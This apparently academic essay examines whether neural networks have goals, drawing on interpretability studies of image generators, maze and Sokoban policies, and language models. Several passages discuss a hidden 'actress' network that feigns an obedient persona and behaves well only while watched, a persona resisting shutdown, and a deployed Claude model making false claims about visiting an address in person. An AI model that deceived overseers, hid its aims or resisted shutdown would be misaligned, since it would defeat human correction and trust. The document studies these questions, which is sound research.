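The argument is mainly about what the weights store, whereas most later experiments examine a network's activity while it processes an input. Millière and Buckner (2026) give an example from grammar in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a language model has to register that "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. A probe can find this information in the model's activity. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased it, agreement between subjects and verbs got worse. So a state can be separate, meaningful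 and effective even though the weights that produce it are also used for many other things. The function vector for opposites and the "rabbit" state are similar cases, and closer to goals.

Such findings undermine the argument that a network has no separate states because its weights are shared. But they don't show that a network could lose one stored fact and keep all the others, as Henry did. Researchers also have to look for each state separately, and some attempts fail. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. They had probably picked up something that correlated with truth in the examples, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

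Alice's case also shows how an intervention can mislead. Suppose we removed the desire that actually moved her, which was to talk to her assistant. She would still go to the office, because her desire to send e-mail would move her instead. Likewise, an experimenter who suppresses one state in a network and sees no change in the output can't conclude that the state had played no part in causing the output.

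The first premise is also open to doubt. The woman in Dennett's example who tells her husband to bring wine can be right about what he wants without having any view about how his brain stores that desire. If everyday psychology makes no claim about storage, the small network is not evidence against it. The 1990 argument is a much stronger objection to the view that goals are internal states than to the view that they are patterns in behaviour.

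### "It only predicts the next token"

A more common doubt about language models is based on how they work or how engineers trained them. Critics say that a model only calculates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, so it cannot believe or want anything.

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues divide arguments against applying mental words to networks into two kinds. In one kind, the technical explanation is supposed to make the mental one superfluous. This works only if the two explanations compete and the technical one is better.

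Causal and mental explanations often don't compete. An account of someone's neurons doesn't normally displace the explanation that she opened the window because she was hot. Similarly, a model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has to predict the next token, and predicting this one is also a logic problem. Millière and Buckner call the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing more sophisticated the "redescription fallacy". They add that it ignores the later training that turns a predictor into an assistant. The fallacy is the reverse of assuming that a network wants to lower its loss. In both cases, someone draws a conclusion about the finished network from its training objective.

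Saying that a model "predicted the next token" is a simpler explanation than one that introduces mental states. But it fits any text, so we can't use it to predict what the model will write. Grzankowski and colleagues contrast it with the claim that a model can work out what other people believe. Psychologists test this ability in children with a story in which Sally puts an object away and Anne moves it while Sally is out, then ask where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can track beliefs, it should also do well on very different problems about what people know.

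However, an informative explanation can still be false. The explanation that the CoinRun policy was trying to get the coin gave observers precise expectations, but it was wrong. The serious alternative to a mental explanation is another specific hypothesis, such as that the model matches superficial features of familiar stories. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this hypothesis also makes predictions, including that the model will fail when an experimenter changes minor details of the story. Deciding between the two explanations requires testing those predictions, because the model would predict tokens under either one.

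Language models sometimes fail such tests. In one riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with people who, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. A model may also fail because of its input. If "strawberry" arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the model doesn't receive the letters individually, which makes them harder to count. These are good reasons not to infer too much from a single failure. But almost any failure could be excused in this way, so anyone who offers such an excuse should have independent evidence for it.

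The second kind of argument is that a system's history rules out mental states altogether. Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that a language model's text has no communicative intent, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what readers think and want, especially when its later training depends on human ratings. They put the burden of proof on the critics, which is fair against the claim that models can't have such states but isn't a reason to say that they do.

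The architectural doubt is strongest for claims about experience. People describe their feelings throughout the training data, so we would expect a model to produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that, in this case, explaining the descriptions by the training data plausibly does compete with explaining them by feelings. This undermines the inference from a model's reports to its having experiences, but it does not affect the claim that a model has a goal, provided the evidence for the goal does not come from the model's description of itself.

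### Words that depend on the mechanism

Grzankowski and colleagues propose "modest inflationism", the view that we can credit a language model with beliefs and desires if we mean these words in an undemanding sense such as Fodor's. They recommend greater caution about consciousness because it requires much more.

An obvious objection is that human beliefs may involve more than Fodor's conditions. If so, a model that meets those conditions has only "F-beliefs", and saying so is trivial. Defenders of the view reply that F-belief is still a real kind of mental state, though one with fewer requirements. Critics will probably dispute the word "mental". But if a game-playing network has an internal state with the content and causal role of a desire to win, its opponent can know what matters for the game without settling whether that state is mental.

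They also count people's readiness to describe language models in mental terms as some evidence that the terms fit. This evidence is weak because, as Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge, people can also mistakenly describe ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, in mental terms. Shevlin (2026) adds in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that companies now deliberately design chatbots to seem human.

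Shevlin, who also worked on the 2025 paper, compares the views that language models are mindless machines, that they are mere role-players, and that they are minimal cognitive agents with something like beliefs and desires. He rejects the usual argument for the first view for much the same reasons, but he thinks the view is partly right. He calls a mental word "deep" if it applies only when the right mechanism is at work, and "shallow" otherwise.

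One of Shevlin's examples is aphantasia, the reported lack of mental imagery. People with aphantasia can do well on tasks that involve imagining an object rotating. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it, so "imagery" is a deep word. "Nausea" is another, and a system without a body or anything like our nervous system is unlikely to feel sick. He thinks "belief" and "desire" are much shallower, since we usually apply them because of how someone behaves over time. If we met aliens with no recognisable emotions or sensations, we would still need to talk about what they believed and wanted.

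That gives architecture a limited role, which seems right, but people disagree about which words are shallow. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's (2018) account, for example, contrary evidence makes a believer uncomfortable, so "belief" is a deep word and language models probably have no beliefs. Shevlin suggests that we stop looking for a single dividing line and describe a state by how far it responds to evidence, combines with other states and carries emotion. This would also distinguish a language model from a chess program, whose "beliefs" are all about one game.

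According to Millière and Buckner, some philosophers regard any talk of a model's beliefs as a category mistake, and others treat it as a useful fiction. David Chalmers wants to look for "generalised" attitudes that need not share every feature of human ones. At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that if we can literally say that a model answered a question, we must also accept that it has the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. This doesn't follow, since a railway departure board can answer a question without having beliefs or intentions.

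Researchers also disagree about agency. Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for the sake of a goal several steps away, a standard that many systems built on language models arguably meet. He thinks that to have desires, a system must also reason with its goals and have learned a coherent set of them. Leonard Dung (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree and rates language models low on autonomy because they act only when prompted. This objection is weaker when ordinary software keeps prompting the model and carries out the instructions it outputs. Millière and Buckner, however, report an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious.

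### The network and the character

A chatbot's text portrays a speaker, usually a helpful assistant that refers to itself as "I". If the assistant writes that it wants to help, the desire might belong to the network, to the assistant as a kind of fictional character, or to nobody. This ambiguity doesn't arise for the CoinRun policy, which moves a character across a screen but doesn't write text in that character's voice.

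Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing roles. As Shevlin explains the idea, we can predict what the assistant will say from its apparent beliefs and goals, just as we follow the motives of a character in a novel, without supposing that anyone really has them. Shanahan and colleagues offered this mainly as a useful way of talking. Shevlin also considers a stronger version, on which no mental states lie behind the role. On that version, we could not say that the network literally has goals, but we could still talk about what the character wants.

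Shevlin's main objection is that role-play normally involves an actor. When an actor plays an angry man, the character sounds angry because the actor intends him to. If the network intends nothing, we need another explanation for why treating the assistant as someone with goals works so well. One possible explanation is that the network produces text in a way that resembles exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The story often makes sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits models that have only learned to continue text, whose voice and personality drift. He finds it less convincing for current assistants, which keep one personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other systems.

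Consistency doesn't strictly require an actor, since later training might make one character far more probable than the others. But whatever keeps the assistant on a task for an hour has to track what the assistant is supposed to achieve and what it has already done, which is part of the causal role of a goal.

Characters can also announce intentions that nothing in the system could carry out. In a 2025 trial that Shevlin describes, Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. The system had no body, so it could do neither. Anthropic could learn something about the character in the text from the statement about deliveries, but nothing about any actual delivery, although the same system was making real decisions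 about the shop.

### The alien actress

Some alignment researchers worry about the opposite case, in which there is an actor whose goals differ from her character's. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) presents this worry in a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir imagines people who capture an intelligent alien and force her to act in a play. She learns her lines perfectly, but her character's obedience doesn't tell the director whether she will rebel after the show. Doomimir argues that obedient text from GPT-4 is likewise no evidence about the aims of the network that produced it.

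Simplicia answers that the alien had her own goals before she saw the script, and learned her lines to avoid punishment. Neither is true of a network at the start of training. This is a good objection to the analogy, but a network could still acquire goals during training. Doomimir expects any sufficiently powerful system to do so, because he thinks it would need a general ability to search for ways to reach whatever end it is given.

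The argument continues in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), also by Davis. Doomimir says that someone can predict a conversation in a bar without being drunk. Simplicia asks why we shouldn't also say that a network can predict the answers to modular addition problems without doing modular addition. Modular addition is addition on a clock, where 10 + 8 makes 6. Researchers have trained small networks on 80% of the addition problems for a "clock" with 59 numbers, and the networks got the rest right.

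The internal workings of networks trained to add numbers on a clock face are well understood. The networks arrange the numbers around a circle, and one type then uses the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies on the line that joins 3 and 9. The midpoints between 1 and 5 and between 10 and 8 lie on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so the line identifies the answer. (All pairs of directly opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, so the network uses a second circle to tell those pairs apart.) A network that finds sums this way is actually adding.

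Doomimir replies that there is nothing to addition besides getting the answers by some such method, whereas being drunk involves more than knowing how drunk people talk. Both examples are sound, but he and Simplicia disagree about whether goals are more like addition or like being drunk. Simplicia says that safety only requires the system to compute good behaviour, whatever else is or isn't inside it. That is enough if the computation keeps control of what the system does, but Doomimir doubts that it would. He points out that an employee has beliefs about what her boss wants, but those beliefs don't take over her brain.

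The employee has other goals, which determine how she uses her beliefs about the boss. A language model may have no other goals. If its representation of what the assistant wants selects the next word, and nothing else in the network can override it, then that representation controls the output as well as describing a goal, and it is hard to see whose goal it is if not the system's. If some other state determines when the model stays in character, the model is more like the actress. The modular addition example shows that a predictor can end up doing what it predicts, but not that every predictor does.

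John Wentworth's October 2023 post, *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, names a related mistake. The mistake is to confuse a symbol, such as the sentence "I don't mind being shut down", with its referent, which is what the sentence is about. In the 2023 dialogue, Simplicia offers a conversation in which GPT-4, as an assistant, accepts being shut down. The conversation shows that the network can write an assistant who accepts shutdown. When Simplicia told GPT-4 to be an obsessive pizza chef, it objected to having its oven turned off for a week.

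Her reply is that one could connect the output to a computer's command line, so that the assistant's agreement would switch the system off. The sentence would then be an action. This matters more as models operate other software, because the character's choices then have effects outside the text. But the evidence would still be about the network together with a particular prompt, and a different prompt might produce a character that refuses.

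### Masks all the way down

Online discussions often call the network a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the friendly assistant its mask. The forum post *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* (2023) suggests that there may be only masks. It gives the example of a model that becomes a benevolent ruler if the first word of the prompt has an even number of letters, and fills the world with paperclips if the number is odd. Each character has a perfectly clear goal once the prompt is given, but saying that the model's own goal is to do one or the other hardly helps anyone predict what it will do.

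A commenter compares the network to an agent that loves making little balls move according to Newton's laws. Someone could arrange the balls to simulate a creature that wants to take over the world, or one that wants a pint of chocolate ice cream, and the agent's own goal would be the same in both cases. The example begins with an agent that loves something, so it assumes what it is meant to show. Another participant argues that a network able to portray a generally intelligent character must be at least as intelligent itself, and would then have goals of its own. The post's author suggests physics as a counterexample, since it can produce people but doesn't appear to be intelligent.

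Another commenter points out that people in this debate switch between the behavioural and internal senses of "goal". The network's behaviour may fit the goal of predicting tokens, but the network would be an agent playing a character only if an internal state steered its behaviour toward a goal.

A researcher could test for an actress by looking for a state that steers the output towards the same goal whichever character the model is playing. One candidate goal is pleasing the user, which Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a model may always be trying to do. The researcher could have the model play a flatterer, a rude critic and the pizza chef, find a state that represents the user's approval in all three, and change it. If this changed only the flatterer's answers, the goal would belong to the flatterer. Behaviour alone might not reveal an actress with plans of her own, because she has a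 reason to stay in character while anyone is watching. Doomimir compares her to a con man who pays back five dollars so that his victim will lend him more.

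## Image generators, intermediate representations and inner goals

Anyone who looks for a hidden actress assumes that training can produce internal states that nobody asked for and that steer the output. Image generators contain some of the clearest examples of such states, and they are the basis of an argument by analogy about goals:

1. Engineers train an image generator only to produce pictures that look like photographs. Nobody specifies what a tree is or which parts of a scene are further away.
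2. The trained network nevertheless has internal states that correspond to trees or to depth, and changing one of these states changes the picture to match.
3. Engineers use the same method, gradient descent, to train networks that act for reward or continue text.
4. Such a network may therefore have internal states that correspond to outcomes, and changing one of these may change what the network does to match.

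The argument supports only "may", but the two cases share more than the training method. A tree covers thousands of pixels that have to fit together, and a state that represents a tree at that spot is an efficient way to coordinate them. A route to a coin likewise consists of many moves that have to fit together. But training doesn't always require such a state. In CoinRun, a network could reach the coin by going right and dodging obstacles, without representing the coin.

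### Trees, doors and chairs

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for such states in generative adversarial networks (GANs), a kind of image generator that diffusion models have since largely replaced. A GAN consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives generated pictures and photographs and estimates which are which. Training changes the generator's weights in the direction that makes these estimates wrong. Each generator in the experiments had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms.

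The later layers of a generator compute the picture from its internal state, so that state must contain the information about any tree in the picture. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether a few units carried this information separately, where a unit is a grid of numbers that covers the whole scene. A separate network labelled the objects in the generated pictures, and they compared these labels with the places where each unit was strongly active:

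overlap = area that the unit and the object share ÷ area that either of them covers

One unit in a network that drew dining rooms had an overlap of 0.34 with tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Most units that matched objects were in the middle layers, while units in the later layers matched edges, colours and materials.

Bau and colleagues then forced units off or on to test whether the units caused objects to appear. In a network that generated images of conference rooms, they switched off the 20 units (out of 512) with the largest effect on each kind of object. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when they define the scene, as chairs define a conference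 room. They mention building codes that require a window in every bedroom, and write that the network "seems to have caught on to that pattern".

When researchers forced on the 20 units for doors at a point on a church wall, a door appeared whose size, material and style suited the building. When they did the same at a point in the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. They describe adding a door as a choice that can be "vetoed later". The same change in an early layer had larger effects on later layers near a building than near trees or sky, but the researchers could not explain how the later layers suppress the door.

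### Whether the generator tries to draw a tree

An image generator's internal state for a tree has the direction of fit of a goal, more like the shopper's list than the detective's. The state forms before the tree appears, and the picture comes to match it. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the state that represents the board has to match the moves already made.

But direction of fit and control are not enough for trying. A player piano produces music that matches the holes in a paper roll, and adding a hole adds a note, but the piano isn't trying to play that note. If the string has snapped, the hammer still swings and the roll moves on, but the piano does nothing else to produce the note.

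Bau and colleagues also found 20 GAN units that caused visible defects in the pictures. Switching them off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time. These units controlled defects much as the tree units controlled trees, yet nobody would say that the network was trying to spoil its pictures. If control over defects doesn't mean that the network was trying to produce them, then control over trees doesn't mean that it was trying to draw trees.

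The tree and door units pass the tests of content and control but fail the test of flexible means. When the sky rules out a door, the network doesn't add a building to hold the door or move the door to the nearest wall. The doors vary only because the same signal has different effects in different surroundings. Chairs are a stronger candidate for flexibility, because the network still produces them after losing 20 units. But other units may have been producing chairs all along, in which case nothing has adapted to the loss. The units also fail the test of persistence, because the generator makes each picture in a single pass and never has an unfinished picture to check and correct.

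### Position and depth in a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt, so it has the opportunity to correct the picture as it goes. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) studied the first version of Stable Diffusion, which newer models have since replaced. It was trained on images and captions, with no information about depth.

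They generated pictures in 15 steps and trained linear probes on the internal state. One probe predicted which pixels belonged to the main object, and another predicted how far away each part of the scene was. Generated pictures come with no correct answers, so two other networks supplied the labels. For the main object, the score was the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap:

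Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of first region + area of second region)

The probes averaged 0.85 at the last step, compared with at most 0.30 for a copy of the network with random weights. The probes could already outline the main object at the second step, when the picture still looked like noise and the network that had supplied the labels couldn't detect an object in it.

To test whether the state affected the picture, Chen and colleagues chose a new region for the object, shifted by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically in a picture 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they changed the internal state until the probe predicted the object in the new region, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. Over about 1,850 trials, the object in the finished picture matched the new region with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69. The unaltered pictures scored 0.46 against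 that region, presumably because many objects were large enough to overlap their own shifted regions. A similar intervention on depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Late in the process, interventions on position did not move the object effectively.

### Repairing a disturbed picture

When the experimenters changed Stable Diffusion's internal state late in the process, it did not paint over part of the picture and start again elsewhere, as a painter could if asked to move a tree in a nearly finished painting. Perhaps too few steps were left, but the partly finished picture may also have had more influence than the altered state.

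The second explanation is plausible because the model's internal state doesn't carry over from one step to the next. The network computes it again at each step from the prompt and the picture so far. The state representing the object's position therefore has both directions of fit. At the beginning of a step it follows the picture, as a belief would, and by the end of the step the picture has changed to match it, as if it were a goal.

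Suppose someone blurs out a half-finished motorbike in a picture that a diffusion model is generating. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, so the model would probably fill the gap with something plausible, perhaps another motorbike. It would repair different kinds of damage in different ways, which looks like using flexible means to reach a goal, but a model that only made every picture more typical of its kind would do this too.

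An unusual object would make a better test. Someone could prompt the model for a tree in a bedroom and erase the tree halfway through. If a wardrobe took its place, the model would only be completing a typical bedroom. If the tree came back, something must have kept it as the target, most obviously the prompt, which still contained the word "tree". The experimenter could then repeat the test, deleting the word at the same moment as the tree. If the tree came back only when the word remained, the lasting target would be a sentence that a person had written, like the plan for a party in Smallville. Chen and colleagues did not test repairs of this kind.

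### Eleven channels for cheese

A network that plays a game receives a new picture after every move, so researchers can see whether it keeps heading for the same place. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze.

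Mini and colleagues tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was not in the corner and the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the number of steps was the same. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals depending on the context.

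About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. The activity in 11 of them showed where the cheese was. To test these 11 channels, researchers replaced their activity with activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the most probable move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Even a network that always sought the cheese wouldn't reach 100%, because the same move can lead towards two different cheese positions.

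Next, they changed just one of the 32,768 numbers at this point in the network, setting it to +5.5. The policy often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though they couldn't send it everywhere. They measured how reliably it took the direct route to a square by averaging the probabilities of the moves along that route:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the score is about 0.71. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 with one channel changed and 0.695 with all eleven changed. This control is partial, since a policy with a probability of 0.695 at every move would complete a ten-move route without a detour less than 3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other, unidentified mechanisms for finding cheese.

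Mini and colleagues call these states goal representations, but they may be closer to beliefs. Their activity changes when the cheese moves, just as a thermostat's reading changes with the room's temperature. Setting one number to +5.5 may be like holding ice against the thermostat's sensor. The change would make the network respond as if there were cheese in a certain place, without affecting its tendency to go to cheese.

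Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activity for the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but the effect was often the same as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference had no effect. If the difference had represented how strongly the network wanted cheese, adding it should have made the network pursue cheese more.

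The network may have no separate state for wanting cheese. Reaching the cheese was always worth 10 points in training, so the network never needed to switch between seeking cheese and avoiding it. The weights that connect the cheese channels to the output could permanently contain the tendency to seek cheese.

The mazes are also a poor test of whether the policy can reach the same goal by different means. They contain no loops, so only one route leads to any square, and blocking it would put the cheese out of reach. The policy takes different turns in different mazes, which is some evidence of flexibility. But it has no memory of earlier moves, so the cheese channels stay active only while the cheese is in the picture or an experimenter keeps changing them.

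### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one that ends up in a corner stays there, and the level may become impossible to solve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a FAR.AI researcher who worked on the two Sokoban studies described here, gave two reasons for preferring the game to mazes in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan. A network can solve a simple maze by filling in dead ends until only the right route is left. A wrong turn in a maze can also be undone, whereas a Sokoban player often has to get the order of the pushes right in advance.

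Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays a box-pushing game. The network keeps an internal state from one move to the next and runs its layers three times before each move. It has no built-in model of the game or procedure for looking ahead. For each square of the board, probes used the 32 numbers stored at that position to predict whether the player would later step onto the square, whether a box would leave it, and in which directions. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first traced a route that was blocked, and then a longer one that worked. In another, the planned route for a box changed from one target to another.

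Bush and colleagues then designed levels with both a short and a long solution. In 200 of these levels, the player could take either of two routes to the boxes. In another 200, it could push the last box along either of two routes to a target. The network normally chose the short solution. The experimenters added the pattern for "never" to its internal state at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route:

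| Layer changed | Player's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the successful trials, the network took a different route but still put the boxes on the targets. This is fairly good evidence of flexible means, because the experimenters had blocked the usual route by changing the network's internal state, and it reached the same end by another. They did point it towards the start of the long route, but it had to work out most of the rest. The result also implies that the state they changed represents a means, because changing a representation of the end should have stopped the network from putting the boxes on the targets.

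*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers can read the plan in a similar network without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store routes. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a square is active if the network is going to push a box right from there. Some of these channels store moves for much later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one channel can hold the second push until the first is over.

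Taufeeque and colleagues tested persistence directly by deleting what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, so that the network had to work out their contents from the board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen route channels. The other channels could still matter a great deal. Eight of them mostly mark the targets, and the network loses little by forgetting the targets because it can see them at every step.

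They also tried to change the network's next action by altering channels. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box routes and 99.7% of the time with a group of channels for the next move. The next-move channels almost completely control what the network does, but they represent nothing beyond that move.

### How the plan forms

The network's weights explain how it builds a plan. Positive values appear next to boxes and targets, and certain weights extend them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete for a box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to make the network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solve a 40-by-40 level. They multiplied the weights that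 extend routes by 1.4, which kept the longer routes stable.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimiser, which they explain as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The network fits that description quite well, but it is less clear that it fits the stricter definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The values in the route channels resemble scores, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network selects the highest. But these values also make up the plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not identify a separate state that represents having every box on a target.

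Training penalised every step by 0.1 points, and the network usually takes the shorter of two routes. Yet the values in its route channels do not measure length. Routes grow by only a few squares at a time, so a shorter one usually connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The network therefore has the goal of saving steps, at least in ordinary levels, if goals are patterns in behaviour. Despite the penalty, it has no such goal if goals are internal states that represent outcomes.

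In the interview with Filan, Garriga-Alonso gave a behavioural reason for thinking the network aims to solve levels. At the start of a level, it often walks back and forth without pushing a box. When he and his colleagues gave it more time to process the first picture before moving, most of this pacing disappeared. The extra time also raised the share of levels it solved by about 5%, although it failed some it had solved before. Pacing therefore seems to give the network more time to compute without doing anything irreversible. This is a clever means to an end, but it may still be a habit. Pacing would have led to more reward in complicated levels, so training could have strengthened it there without the network representing its purpose.

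Garriga-Alonso thinks trained networks probably aren't single coherent agents, and that this one may have other tendencies, such as simply going right. He had hoped to recognise planning in larger networks by finding places where they compare a set of numbers and act on the highest. Filan objected that such a comparison doesn't show that a goal is long-term, because someone who likes waving his left arm could score every possible action by how much it involves doing that.

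### Rhymes, classifiers and the four tests

The evidence from language models is more limited. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations like the one in Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude's "rabbit" rhyme are valid only for a particular prompt, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input. "Rabbit" may also be only a means of completing the rhyme. If Claude ended the line with "habit" after the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it kept the rhyme by using a different word, much as the Sokoban network took a different route to the same targets.

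A more general method would be to train a classifier to detect goal-directed networks from their internal activity. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera did this by comparing networks trained with sparse and dense loss functions, on the assumption that sparse ones produce goal-directedness. Such a classifier may only detect a network's training method, and it doesn't identify the network's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that we can always make a goal more specific applies here too.

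The following table applies the four goal tests to the states that the experimenters changed. A network might pass a test even if none of these states passes it by itself.

| Internal state | Content | Control | Flexible means | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and door units (Bau and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, where the surroundings allow the object | No | No, the picture takes a single pass |
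| Position of the main object (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in the early steps | Untested | Partly, but the network recomputes it from the picture at each step |
| Cheese channels (Mini and colleagues) | Yes, but perhaps as a belief about where the cheese is | Partly | Weak evidence, since each square has only one route to it | Only while the cheese is visible |
| Routes in Sokoban (Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes, future moves and pushes | Yes | Not the route itself, though the network can find another | Yes, from move to move |
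| "Rabbit" in Claude's rhyme | Yes | Yes | Untested | For about a line |

The Sokoban network comes closest to passing all four tests, but the definition of a goal requires a single state to pass them all, and this network relies on more than one. The routes have control and persistence, while the boxes' arrival on the targets stays the same when the route changes.

### One step in a longer chain

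Suppose someone is planning to get a banana, and a surgeon can alter the state in her brain that represents bananas. She might then reach for an apple instead. If she wanted the banana because she was hungry, she would still be looking for food, so the surgeon would have changed one step of her plan but not its purpose. The change might not affect what she does at all, because other parts of her brain could compensate for it and lead her back to the banana.

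A state that passes the tests of content and control may therefore be only one step in a longer chain, and changing it may not change what the system pursues. In Sokoban, changing the state made the network take a different route to the same targets. We know this only because the game has an obvious goal that the experimenters could check. A researcher who changes a state in a language model and sees a different answer may not know which goal to check.

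A natural next experiment would be to change the Sokoban channels that mark the targets, which come earlier in the causal chain. An experimenter could add a target that isn't on the board and see whether the network pushed a box there, found another route when a wall blocked the first, and kept going over many moves. If it did, a single state would have redirected the whole plan. But the problem from the maze would return, because the network might just be responding as if there were a target on that square. The experimenter would have changed where the network represents the targets, but not its tendency to push boxes onto them.

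Someone who expects a network to have an ultimate objective can reply that researchers should keep moving up the chain, since changing that objective would redirect all of the network's planning at once, which should make it easier to recognise than any single step. But the chain need not end in an internal state. In a language model, it may end in the prompt. In Sokoban, every training level had the same aim, putting boxes on targets, so no separate state was needed to set the aim, and the network's weights may favour routes that lead to targets. An experimenter could still change the aim by changing the weights, but the same weights help build the routes, so it would be hard to do this without also changing how well the network plans.

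## Whether causal structure settles the goal, and what goal talk adds

To say that a channel in the Sokoban network stores a route is to match part of the network with a step in a procedure that people can understand. If several different procedures match the same network equally well, then describing causal roles is partly a matter of interpretation, much as describing goals is. Critics of goal talk often assume that goals depend partly on interpretation but that experiments can settle causal roles.

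### A network that adds three numbers

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of these matches. It relates a detailed causal model, such as a network, to a simpler one, such as a short procedure. Suppose a small network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. Someone suggests that it works in two steps:

S = a + b
output = S + c

The outputs can't confirm this, because a network that added b and c first would give the same totals. So an experimenter runs the network on 4, 5 and 7, where S should be 9, and saves the part of the internal state that supposedly holds S. She then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, where S should be 3, but overwrites that part with the saved copy. The output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if the summary is right, or 1 + 12 = 13 if that part holds b + c instead. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score a summary by how often it correctly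 predicts the results of such swaps.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition, in which T translates states of the network into states of the summary:

T(result of the network after an intervention) = result of the summary after the corresponding intervention

A summary that meets this condition is right about what would happen as well as what does happen. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition doesn't specify where in the network each of the summary's variables is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable in the summary its own group of variables in the network.

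Even the stricter version can allow more than one summary. Suppose the network's middle layer copies a, b and c into three units, and the output unit adds them up. If we treat the first two units as the group that holds a + b, copying both from the other run gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted. If we treat the last two as the group that holds b + c, copying them gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, also as predicted. Both summaries pass every test of this kind, although the network never adds two of the numbers before adding the third.

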